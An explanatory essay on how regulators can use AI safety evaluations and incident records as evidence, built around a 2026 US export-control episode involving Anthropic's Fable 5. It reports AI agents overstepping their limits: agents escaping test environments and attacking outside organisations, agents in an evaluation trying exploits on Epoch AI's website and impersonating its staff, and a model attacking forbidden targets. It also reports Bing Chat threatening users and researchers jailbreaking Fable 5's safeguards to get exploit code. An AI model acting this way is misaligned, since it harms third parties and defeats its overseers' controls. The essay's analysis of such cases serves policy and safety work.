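# AI safety evaluations and incident records as evidence for regulation

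## Who produces the evidence and who has to use it

AI safety evaluations are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. AI incident records describe events in which an AI system contributed to harm or nearly did. Technical researchers at AI companies, government institutes and a handful of independent organisations produce the evaluations. A smaller and largely separate community of editors, non-profits and international bodies compiles the incident records, much as aviation authorities collect accident reports. Governments now use both when they write AI laws, question companies or restrict a model. Most of the people who produce this evidence do not write for regulators, and the officials who use it have to judge how far they can rely on it.

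### The Fable 5 decision

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both run on the same underlying model, which, according to Anthropic, finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the best human experts. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with heavy safeguards, mainly classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block anything resembling preparation for a cyberattack. It released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work.

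Three days later, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the step as unprecedented for AI models. Anthropic shut both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and both sides confirmed the decision that night, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

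What could an official advising on that letter have learned from test reports, and what from incident records?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had approved the release. An official could learn from results like these how much effort skilled attackers had spent without success. The results did not rule out narrower jailbreaks, and Anthropic had said at launch that somebody would probably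 find one.

Researchers at Amazon prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report and acted.

Incident records would have been nearly useless here. The model was three days old, nobody had reported any harm from it, and most definitions of an incident exclude a demonstration that injures no one. At best, the official could have looked up what attackers had done with older, weaker models.

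The decision appears to have depended on one finding from an informal test by outsiders. Anthropic later gave the same exploit task to at least eight other models, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration. If that is right, Amazon's finding was weak evidence of any danger specific to Fable 5, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. The administration also had other concerns. Dawn reported a fear that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and a senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's response to the problem. A safeguard test provides only indirect evidence about who will obtain a model, and almost none about how its maker will behave under pressure.

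### Evaluations and the people who run them

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when the testers push it to do its best, such as whether it can find a flaw in a program and write a working attack. A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether an agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) breaks into a server when that would let it finish its task faster. A regulator worried about criminals misusing a model needs capability results, while one worried that the model will misbehave unprompted needs propensity results as well.

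It also matters whether testers examined the bare model or the finished product. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards, so a capability evaluation of the bare model would give the same result for both. Judging whether Fable 5 was fit for general sale therefore depended on red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to get the finished product to produce blocked behaviour.

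Developers' safety teams run most of these tests. They have the fullest access and the most at stake, and they usually publish their results with a new model in a long document, often called a system card. Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or examine its safety claims. METR, a non-profit in California, publishes measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete on their own, along with reviews of developers' risk reports. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before and after release and publishes research on their capabilities, behaviour and safeguards.

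The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to the page of that name that sets out its tasks on the website of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The centre is part of NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department. Accounts of the June episode call it CAISI. The centre tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see the models' full capability. The centre has published assessments of Chinese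 models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and guidance on evaluation methods. It has lately begun to work on incidents too. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) outlined the problem for NIST in May, and the centre has since issued practices for handling incidents that arise while developers train and test models.

### Incidents and the people who record them

An incident is an event in which an AI system is implicated in harm. A near miss could have caused harm but did not, and collections differ on whether to count it as an incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses the broader term "hazard" for any event or circumstance in which an AI system could plausibly lead to harm.

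Incident databases can classify the same event differently. In Miaoli, Taiwan, a fraudster used AI-generated photographs to ask an 81-year-old man for money, supposedly for a funeral, but bank staff and police recognised the images in time. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) would class this as near harm, its term for a near miss, because somebody outside the system stepped in. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down would not usually count as near harm, because a built-in safeguard worked. OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists the Miaoli case as a full incident, although the man lost nothing.

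Four public collections come up most often:

- The AI Incident Database, which a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, publishes numbered records that editors write from news stories, official notices and public submissions. It added 148 of them in May, June and July 2026. Its editors record allegations and do not rule on whether they are true.
- The OECD's monitor is automated. As OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains, a news service supplies clusters of articles that touch on AI, and language models sort each event into incident, hazard or neither. On 5 December 2026 the monitor held about 19,660 incidents and hazards. The total includes warnings: one of that day's hazards was a speech by the head of MI6, the British foreign intelligence service.
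- The AIAAIC Repository is an independent public spreadsheet. Its keepers include controversies as well as incidents, and cover algorithms and automation as well as AI.
- MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes, has no cases of its own. A language model sorts 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by risk, cause and severity. An official who finds the same trend in the database and in the tracker has found it once.

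### Looking ahead and looking back

Evaluators run tests under controlled conditions to find out what a model might do. They fix the model version, the instructions and the safeguards, and they can repeat the test. If two models then behave differently, evaluators have grounds for attributing the difference to the models. Incident editors record harm that has already happened under conditions nobody controlled. Often their only source is a newspaper article that gives neither the model version nor what the user typed.

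Pre-release tests and incident records each reveal failures that the other misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests before release cover failures that somebody anticipated, while real use reveals others through novel attacks or uses that no designer had in mind. Incident records contain nothing about a model before it is in use, which is when an official deciding on its release needs evidence. Waiting for incidents to accumulate is also a poor way to regulate a harm that would be catastrophic the first time it occurred.

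Test results also go out of date. During the two and a half weeks of the controls, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. The product that returned on 1 July therefore had different safeguards from the one red-teamed for thousands of hours before launch. CAISI tested both versions and, according to Anthropic, found both very strong.

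A safety test can itself become an incident. In late October 2026, Trajectory Labs, a firm that builds safety evaluations, was testing publicly available models when the agents attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. Epoch had neither approved nor been notified of at least one of the three events. The AI Incident Database recorded them as Incident 1828.

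*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised lawmakers to use observed harms and adversarial tests together, along with modelling, simulation and the history of other technologies. It noted that randomised trials can often be required in medicine, whereas AI does not yet have a rigorous science of evaluation. The advice seems sensible for a legislature, but it is harder to apply for an agency assessing one model with one disputed finding.

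### The officials and their decisions

Legislatures write the rules. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. In California, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. US federal agencies have mostly had to use older powers, as the Commerce Department did when it invoked a 2018 export control statute. Courts get involved last, usually after someone has suffered harm.

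| Decision | Who decides | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a rule | Legislatures | A kind of harm is likely or serious enough to justify a duty on many companies |
| Setting a threshold | Legislatures, agencies | Some measurable quantity separates the models or events that matter from the rest |
| Opening an inquiry | The AI Office, agencies | There is reason to question a particular company |
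| Restricting a model | Agencies | This model, in its current version, poses a danger that justifies the cost to its users |
| Assigning liability | Courts | This system caused this harm, and a particular party must answer for it |

Evidence that is good enough for one of these decisions may be far too weak for another. The OECD's monitor reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, after both companies disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked outside organisations. Such disclosures are ample reason to investigate, but they would not settle who should pay for the damage. Incident collections can also treat causation loosely. The monitor logged a lawsuit and settlement over Meta's platforms and teenagers' mental health as an incident, and its machine-written explanation treats the settlement as recognition that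 the platforms caused the harm. Parties who settle normally admit nothing, and a court in a later case would have to decide causation afresh.

Thresholds are also a problem because someone has to choose them. New York's legislators first tied their definition of a safety incident to death or serious injury for at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage, but later adopted California's definition instead. At the federal level, an executive order of June 2026 provides for a government benchmark to measure when a model's hacking ability becomes dangerous. Just Security, a legal affairs journal, called this a sturdy foundation but regretted that review remains voluntary. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly completed the accompanying framework in August and declined to publish it,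 so outsiders cannot check a model against the threshold.

### What researchers publish and what regulators need

Researchers publish to learn something or to warn somebody. The editors of the AI Incident Database want developers to stop repeating one another's mistakes, and a well-sourced allegation is often enough for that. The MIT team calls its trends indicative and acknowledges that it has not yet completed a systematic validation study. The OECD does not independently verify the news reports behind its monitor. These limits are acceptable in a research tool, but a regulator needs findings that are comparable across companies, arrive in time, can be traced to a specific model and developer, and withstand challenges from the company's lawyers and engineers.

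Even evaluations are hard to compare with one another. Anthropic wrote after the June episode that the industry has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and that governments therefore have no agreed standard for when to act. A developer that has done thousands of hours of red-teaming might know less about its safeguards than one that has done half as many hours with better attackers.

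Epoch AI's account of the Trajectory tests is careful and prompt. It names no model or developer because Epoch had not been able to verify which were involved. That is good practice for a researcher, but an official who wanted to question the developer would not know whom to contact.

Delay is worse for incident records. Taipei prosecutors say that a romance-scam ring began using voice-changing software on its victims in 2022. They indicted 57 people in September 2026, and the case reached the front page of the AI Incident Database in November. The delay matters little to a researcher studying fraud, but a regulator with earlier evidence might have acted against the software four years sooner.

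The June order is a discouraging example of how evidence holds up when a decision is challenged. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specifics and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The government had not published the order when lawyers first examined it in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that the decision had gone through no interagency review and had needed none (S&P Global, 2026). With so little information available, critics speculated about the government's motives. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the administration was pursuing an existing feud with the company. If the government had published a test result and a threshold, both sides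 could at least have argued about the same facts, though this would not have ended the argument.

Officials want answers to some questions that nobody is investigating. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that policymakers are rarely briefed because there are too few experts, and that the briefings they do get are bland. IFP argues that no one has the resources to find out, for example, whether AI systems already running on the government's classified networks have exploitable vulnerabilities. It wants CAISI to have a team with the access and skill to answer that question.

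## How much evidence a regulator needs before acting

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 after one informal finding and lifted the restriction eighteen days later. A thorough study of what the model added to attackers' abilities would have given the department stronger evidence, but it would probably have taken months, with the model on sale throughout.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of choice the evidence dilemma. AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. The previous edition, which Bommasani and colleagues quoted in their advice to California, had warned only that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary.

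The report traces the dilemma to two causes. The first is that scientists cannot reliably predict what a new model will do, and tests before release are a poor guide to how it behaves in use. The second is that developers know things outsiders do not, such as what data they trained on and what went wrong during development. More research would improve scientific understanding, but only disclosure would reduce the secrecy. Competition between companies and slow legislatures make the dilemma worse, even where good evidence exists.

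Developers have also had to decide whether to act on incomplete evidence. In 2025, several released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. None had shown that the danger was real. Being unable to rule out a danger is a much lower standard of evidence than showing that it exists, and it is a reasonable standard when the precaution imposes a fairly small burden.

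### The case for evidence-based policy

The 2026 report makes no policy recommendations. Twenty scholars led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University published recommendations in *Science* in July 2025, and Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), an interview with Bommasani, outlines their reasoning. They start from the view that scientific understanding should inform policy but that politics often prevents this.

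Fields differ on what counts as credible evidence. Health officials usually want randomised trials or observations of patients, while economic officials also accept forecasts from theoretical models. AI has no settled norm, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) attributes the lack of a stable scientific consensus to the pace of technological change. A regulator who adopted the standards of medicine could never act to prevent a catastrophe, because nobody can run a trial of one.

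Bommasani and colleagues favoured the broader norm in their California report, observing that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. The comparison is only partly convincing, because physicists have an excellent theory of nuclear explosions and nobody has a comparable theory of what a language model will do.

Evidence must also help an official choose between measures. The *Science* paper recommends concentrating on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond what existing technology poses. It also recommends strengthening defences outside AI. Better software security, for instance, would protect against attackers whether or not they use AI.

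Because the present evidence is often inadequate, the last step in the argument is that policy should produce more of it. The paper proposes several ways to do this:

- Governments would encourage developers to test models before release and to involve outside testers. Both would publish the conditions of the tests, including who paid, how much time and access the testers had, and whether they were free to disclose unfavourable results.
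- Large developers would have to tell the public, as well as governments, more about their safety practices.
- Officials would monitor harm after release through a reporting system like those for cyberattacks.
- Researchers who test models in good faith would get legal protection, known as a safe harbour. Measuring misuse often requires jailbreaking a model, which breaches most developers' terms of service and can cost a researcher an account or lead to a lawsuit.
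- Governments would help experts establish where they agree and what remains uncertain.

The paper also favours agreeing in advance which findings should lead to which responses.

### Marginal risk and its baseline

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed a framework for assessing the marginal risk of models that anyone can download, meaning the risk they add beyond existing alternatives. If a model explains how to grow a pathogen, but a search engine finds the same explanation in minutes, the model adds little risk. They concluded that existing research could not establish the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

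Anthropic defended Fable 5 on the grounds that other models could write the same exploit, which is an argument about marginal risk. It is a good argument about the single task in Amazon's report, but it leaves open whether Fable 5 could help attackers in ways the other models could not.

Any argument about how much risk an AI system adds depends on the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that the baseline could be a world without current AI systems, one with competitors' systems, or one with systems that include the company's own. If companies may count the models they expect their competitors to release, each can behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will. The paper also recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

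*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that total risk could grow exponentially if each model is compared with those already available. Suppose each new model makes some attack 10% more likely than the previous model did, and regulators accept a 10% increase each time. After ten releases, the attack is about 2.6 times as likely as it was at the start, although regulators never approved an increase of more than 10% at once.

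A fixed baseline, such as what an attacker could do with a search engine in 2022, does not shift as new models are released. It is less useful for decisions about individual models, because blocking a new model achieves little once others offer the same capability. A regulator probably needs both a fixed baseline, to judge whether the whole industry needs a rule, and one that includes currently available models, to judge whether restricting a particular model would help.

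### The case against a high bar

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence can prevent regulators from ever getting it. It appeared five months before the *Science* paper and mainly criticized an earlier article by many of the scholars who wrote that paper. The earlier article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), said that the evidence behind any "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard". California's governor used similar language when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in September 2024.

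Casper and colleagues accept that policy needs evidence. They object that the evidence which happens to exist is a biased sample of the risks:

- Companies choose what to reveal. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on the technical and organisational choices behind this.
- Some harms are harder to measure. Developers can easily train a model not to insult an ethnic group, but it may still associate the group with negative stereotypes in ways that simple tests miss.
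- Unprecedented harms leave no record. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings.
- AI companies employ or fund many of the researchers. Commenters on proposed US rules may also introduce evidence that narrows the options to those they favour, as *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes.

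Warnings existed before the Challenger disaster, but decision-makers gave them too little weight against a clean record. The example therefore supports a slightly different conclusion from the one it is meant to illustrate. A regulator who took the *Science* paper's broad view of evidence could have acted on the warnings.

Some industries have called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. Robust studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s. Bommasani and colleagues recount that tobacco manufacturers responded in 1954 by funding public statements that stressed uncertainty. The US Surgeon General formally confirmed the link in 1964, and the first federal requirement, two years later, was a one-line warning on cigarette packets. Oil companies behaved similarly. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly described such projections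 as uncertain or speculative.

Casper and colleagues quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who came to regret his part in the industry's campaign. He wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay."

A useful argument against waiting is that delay can stop anyone from collecting the evidence. Lawyers advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may later obtain the documents. A company with no duty to record risks therefore has a reason not to, and a regulator who waits for its records may never get them.

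### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues base their proposed solution on a distinction between two types of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, much as a ban on an ingredient limits food producers. Process regulation governs how developers go about their work, and is comparable to requiring nutrition labels. Ignorance about a risk can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation, but it is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner.

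"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists fifteen process measures. Governments would set up AI institutes to study risks and evaluate systems. Developers would register their most advanced models and document each model's basic characteristics, intended uses, computing resources, security and shutdown procedures. They would assess risks internally, commission independent assessments, explain how they plan to reduce the risks, and monitor the model after release. They would also report incidents and label AI-generated content. The law would protect whistleblowers, give regulators the full documents and give the public redacted copies, and let courts compare a defendant's documents with its competitors'.

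The comparison in court is meant to give companies a reason to document carefully, since one with sparse records would look bad beside its rivals. None of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues reviewed in February 2025 allowed this comparison. The European Union had nine of the fifteen measures fully in place and five in part, while the United Kingdom had only its institute. Laws have changed since then, notably in California, where SB 53 introduced reporting duties.

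### Where the two sides part

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both want outside testing, disclosure, monitoring and incident reports, and both cite tobacco and fossil fuels as warnings. The *Science* paper cites the Casper critique when it acknowledges past misuse of evidence-based policy, and does not repeat the 2024 call for a high evidentiary standard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, also urges policymakers to set up reporting by leading developers as a source of evidence.

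The *Science* paper would require disclosure but only encourage testing before release, while Casper and colleagues would also let governments require independent assessments. Casper and colleagues regard estimates of future marginal risk as speculative to some degree. An official told to establish marginal risk before acting could therefore wait a very long time.

Defenders of a demanding standard have a good reply to the tobacco comparison. By 1964 the evidence against smoking was strong enough to meet almost any honest standard. Regulation was weak because companies disputed and obscured that evidence, so a lower standard might not have changed much. Casper and colleagues can answer that companies that profit from delay will always argue that the evidence is too weak, and that evidence for an unprecedented catastrophe cannot meet a demanding standard before the catastrophe happens. This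 answer seems right for catastrophes, but it is less persuasive for harms such as fraud, where cases accumulate and a premature rule could easily target the wrong practice.

Casper and colleagues are too quick to call the burdens of process regulation light. They describe the downside of a registration rule as some unnecessary paperwork, which is fair, but an independent assessment takes staff, computing power and access to sensitive parts of a model. If a developer must complete one before release, the requirement delays the product and partly works as a restriction.

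Casper and colleagues pointed out that five of the seventeen people who signed the 2024 article had company affiliations that it did not disclose. The *Science* paper lists such affiliations. A policymaker should know about these ties when reading advice on how long to wait, although they do not settle who is right.

### An illustrative threshold

Neither side says how much evidence is enough for a particular decision. One approach is to ask how probable a harm must be before a rule is worth its cost.

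Take an invented example. A rule costs 50 million dollars, the harm would cost 2 billion, and the rule halves the probability of the harm. If that probability is p without the rule, the rule prevents an expected loss of p × 0.5 × 2 billion, or p × 1 billion. Acting pays once p exceeds 5%. In general, it pays when

p > C / (r × H)

where C is the cost of the rule, H is the cost of the harm, and r is the proportion of the probability that the rule removes.

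The official does not need an exact value for p. The experts' disagreement does not affect the decision if credible estimates run from 6% to 30%, but it does if they run from 1% to 20%. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly recommends asking whether the same action remains justified under each credible possibility.

The effectiveness of the rule matters as much as the danger. A rule that reduced the probability of harm by only a tenth would be worth adopting only if that probability were above 25%. Model evaluations and incident records mostly provide evidence about the danger, so an official with plenty of both may still know little about whether the proposed rule would work.

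The threshold for acting is lower when the harm would be irreversible. If the official valued the loss at 10 billion because nobody could repair the damage, acting would be worthwhile at any probability of harm above 1%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also recommends safety margins in thresholds, because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly.

The possibility of better data can be a reason to wait. Suppose that the official puts p, the probability of harm, at 8%. There is a 20% chance that the model has a dangerous capability, which would make the probability of harm 40%, and an 80% chance that the model is harmless. A year of study would show whether the model has the capability, but a quarter of the danger falls within that year.

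Imposing the rule immediately gives an expected net gain of 30 million. Waiting loses the first year's protection, worth 20 million, but in four cases out of five it avoids the 50 million cost of an unnecessary rule, which saves 40 million on average. The expected net gain from waiting is therefore 20 million higher.

The table compares this choice with three others and leaves out the cost of the study. For the provisional rule, it assumes that 10 million of the cost falls in the first year and that lifting the rule saves the rest.

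| Choice | Expected net gain if the harm costs 2 billion | Expected net gain if the harm is irreversible and costs 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Impose a permanent rule now | 30 million | 350 million |
| Wait a year, study the model, and impose the rule only if it is dangerous | 50 million | 290 million |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, and then impose the rule | 10 million | 250 million |
| Impose the rule now, study the model, and lift the rule if it is harmless | 62 million | 382 million |

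When the harm is irreversible, waiting for data is worse than acting immediately. Waiting without learning anything is the worst choice in both columns, which supports Casper and colleagues' emphasis on rules that produce evidence. In the 2 billion case, waiting for data would lose its entire advantage over a permanent rule if the study missed 40% of dangerous models.

Economists use the term "real option" for the right to postpone a costly commitment until more is known. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of companies deciding whether to adopt AI, shows why a limited trial can be better than either committing or waiting if the company learns something it can use later. The provisional rule does best in the table for much the same reason. That result depends on officials actually lifting the rule, and on researchers being able to study the AI model while the rule is in force. A complete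 ban would cut off evidence from ordinary use.

All of these figures depend on an estimated probability, which for rare harms may be little more than a guess. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), a theoretical economics paper, proposes a fixed tax on risky research combined with a strict limit on experimentation, a policy meant to work however a developer learns about its technology. Governments would still have to decide how much risk to tolerate, and *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major regulatory framework has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms.

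### Disclosure, restriction and penalty

A duty to disclose needs the least evidence. Suppose a disclosure rule costs $1 million and reduces the probability of the $2 billion harm by a twentieth. The rule's expected benefit exceeds its cost if the probability of harm without it is above 1%. The regulator needs a plausible risk and a reason to think the information would help, but doesn't have to show that any company has done something wrong.

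A regulator still faces limits on what it can demand. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) examine how much testing EU law can justify. They point out that work on evidence-based policy has not answered this question. Several of them work at the European AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity. Under EU law, a required evaluation must be suitable, meaning that it gives the regulator useful information about the risk. It must also be necessary, meaning that no less burdensome test would do the job equally well. Finally, its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit.

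Mougan and colleagues use three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws to illustrate how a regulator could demand evidence in stages. HonestCyberEval is cheap and directs the model to the relevant code. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but success on the test is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers more vulnerabilities and appears to cost the most. A regulator could require HonestCyberEval first and move to the others if the model succeeds or other signs of higher risk emerge, so that each result helps to justify the next demand. Precaution is also a binding principle of EU administrative law, and Mougan and colleagues take it to support further testing until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate.

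Restricting a product requires more evidence because it burdens users and a developer who may have broken no rule. The regulator needs evidence both that the product is dangerous and that the restriction would reduce the danger, so marginal risk is important. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* advises assessors to adjust the evidence they require according to how severe and reversible errors would be and what alternatives are available. Where feasible, they should set the standard before testing begins so that nobody can change it to fit the result.

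A short, reversible restriction can rest on weaker evidence than a permanent ban. *CENTRY* (2026), a technical proposal for monitoring AI systems, gives a small-scale example. The operator disconnects a system's data source when confidence that the source poses a raised risk passes a set level. Above 90%, the operator also requires two approved sources to agree before the system gives a high-confidence answer. The operator can take both steps before anyone establishes whether the system's original answer was wrong, because the operator can undo them. University of Cambridge researchers and their co-authors suggest a related approach for digital technology in general, called "minimum viable evidence", in which policymakers would adjust how much evidence of harm they require before they begin testing remedies.

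The Fable 5 order was reversible in this sense. But if the letter was as vague as Anthropic said, the order was a poor model for a provisional restriction, because the company could not tell what finding would end it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines whether the precautionary principle in international law requires governments to take such precautions against potentially irreversible damage or only justifies them. If it only justifies them, a government that chooses to wait has broken no obligation.

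To impose a penalty, a regulator has to prove that a particular company broke an existing duty, and a forecast of future harm cannot prove that. The 5% threshold would be far too low here, because fining every company with a 5% chance of being guilty would punish about nineteen innocent companies for each guilty one. Amazon's finding could have justified a demand for Anthropic's test results, and perhaps a brief restriction, but not a penalty, because a jailbreak does not by itself show that a developer has broken a rule.

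Some breaches are easy to prove. If the law requires a developer to report an incident within a fixed period, the regulator can penalise a missing report without establishing what caused the incident or how likely it is to happen again.

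## What a test score measures

Test scores make up much of the evidence that a regulator can demand from a developer. To argue from a score to a risk, an official has to defend five claims:

1. The model scored X on the test.
2. A score of X shows that the model has some ability A.
3. Ability A is enough to cause harm H.
4. Somebody would use the model to cause H, or the model would do it unprompted.
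5. The safeguards would not prevent it.

Running the test settles only the first claim. The other four need separate evidence, some of which is not about the model.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested biological risk at several points along this chain. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the best models beat people with PhDs by up to 60% on a set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions. That score is good evidence of knowledge, but a model can know a lot of biology and still be useless in a laboratory. AISI therefore also asked models to write laboratory protocols, and tried out some of the protocols in a real laboratory.

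To find out whether this ability would help someone do something dangerous, AISI compared non-experts who used AI models with non-experts who had only the internet. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. This result bears much more directly on harm than the quiz score does, but someone with a feasible protocol would still have to recover the virus and then use it in an attack.

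No test of a model can measure how many people would attempt such an attack, so officials have to get that number from intelligence services or assume one. Red-teaming provides some evidence about the safeguards. AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested, but of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to break as the other.

Testers sometimes turn off safeguards on purpose. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests that AISI ran before OpenAI released the model. AISI turned off the classifiers that block cyberattacks to see what the model would attempt without them. GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. An official could reasonably worry about the model's tendencies based on this result, but could not work out from it how often the finished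 product would complete such an attack.

To show that a model is dangerous, testers must establish every part of the chain. Developers can show that it is safe by establishing that one part fails, and they usually argue either that the model lacks the ability or that the safeguards will hold. A test meant to show danger should use a task that only a dangerous model could complete. Showing safety instead requires a task that every dangerous model would complete, so that failure is evidence of safety. HonestCyberEval is better suited to showing safety because it gives the model a head start.

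### Stating the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, made an early case for forcing developers to spell out the assumptions in this kind of reasoning. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley. As they describe it, developers think of ways in which a model could cause harm, design simpler "proxy" tasks, try to get the model to complete them, and take precautions if it succeeds. A developer who concludes that a failing model is safe has made three assumptions:

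- The testers thought of every important route to the harm.
- A model that fails the proxy task would also fail at the real one.
- The testers got the model to do its best.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions when the danger comes from human criminals. Domain experts can anticipate much of what criminals would try, and testers can work with versions of the model that the public never gets. They are far more pessimistic about a model that acts on its own, because it might find a way to cause harm that no human would think of and that does not require the skills the proxy task tests.

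Predicting what the next model will do requires further assumptions. Developers look for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop when they find them. This works only if the precursors do come first, and early enough for someone to notice. AISI's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, warns that AI systems which speed up AI research could make capabilities advance faster than anyone can measure them, which would leave less time between a precursor and the dangerous ability that follows it.

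Under Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, developers would publish their assumptions with a justification, and outside experts would review both. Development of a high-risk system would stop if the justification was inadequate. Taken literally, this rule would stop all such development, since Barnett and Thiergart also say nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions. The duty to publish is much easier to defend, because it would take developers little effort and would show a regulator where to ask questions.

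Two years later, testers have voluntarily adopted some of this. For example, the appendix to AISI's trends report lists reasons its results may understate what models can do. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. But Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* that the Act does not specify which technical evaluations provide meaningful evidence. A developer can therefore comply by running a test without anyone having examined how it relates to the risk.

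### Validity and reliability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when someone repeats it or a different person grades it. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

The benchmark τ-bench, which tests whether an AI agent can serve the customers of a simulated airline or shop, has a validity problem. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) recounts a finding by Zhu and colleagues that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. The grader compares the final state of a database with the correct one, so doing nothing succeeds whenever the database should be left unchanged. An agent that scores 40% may therefore be mediocre at customer service or may do almost nothing.

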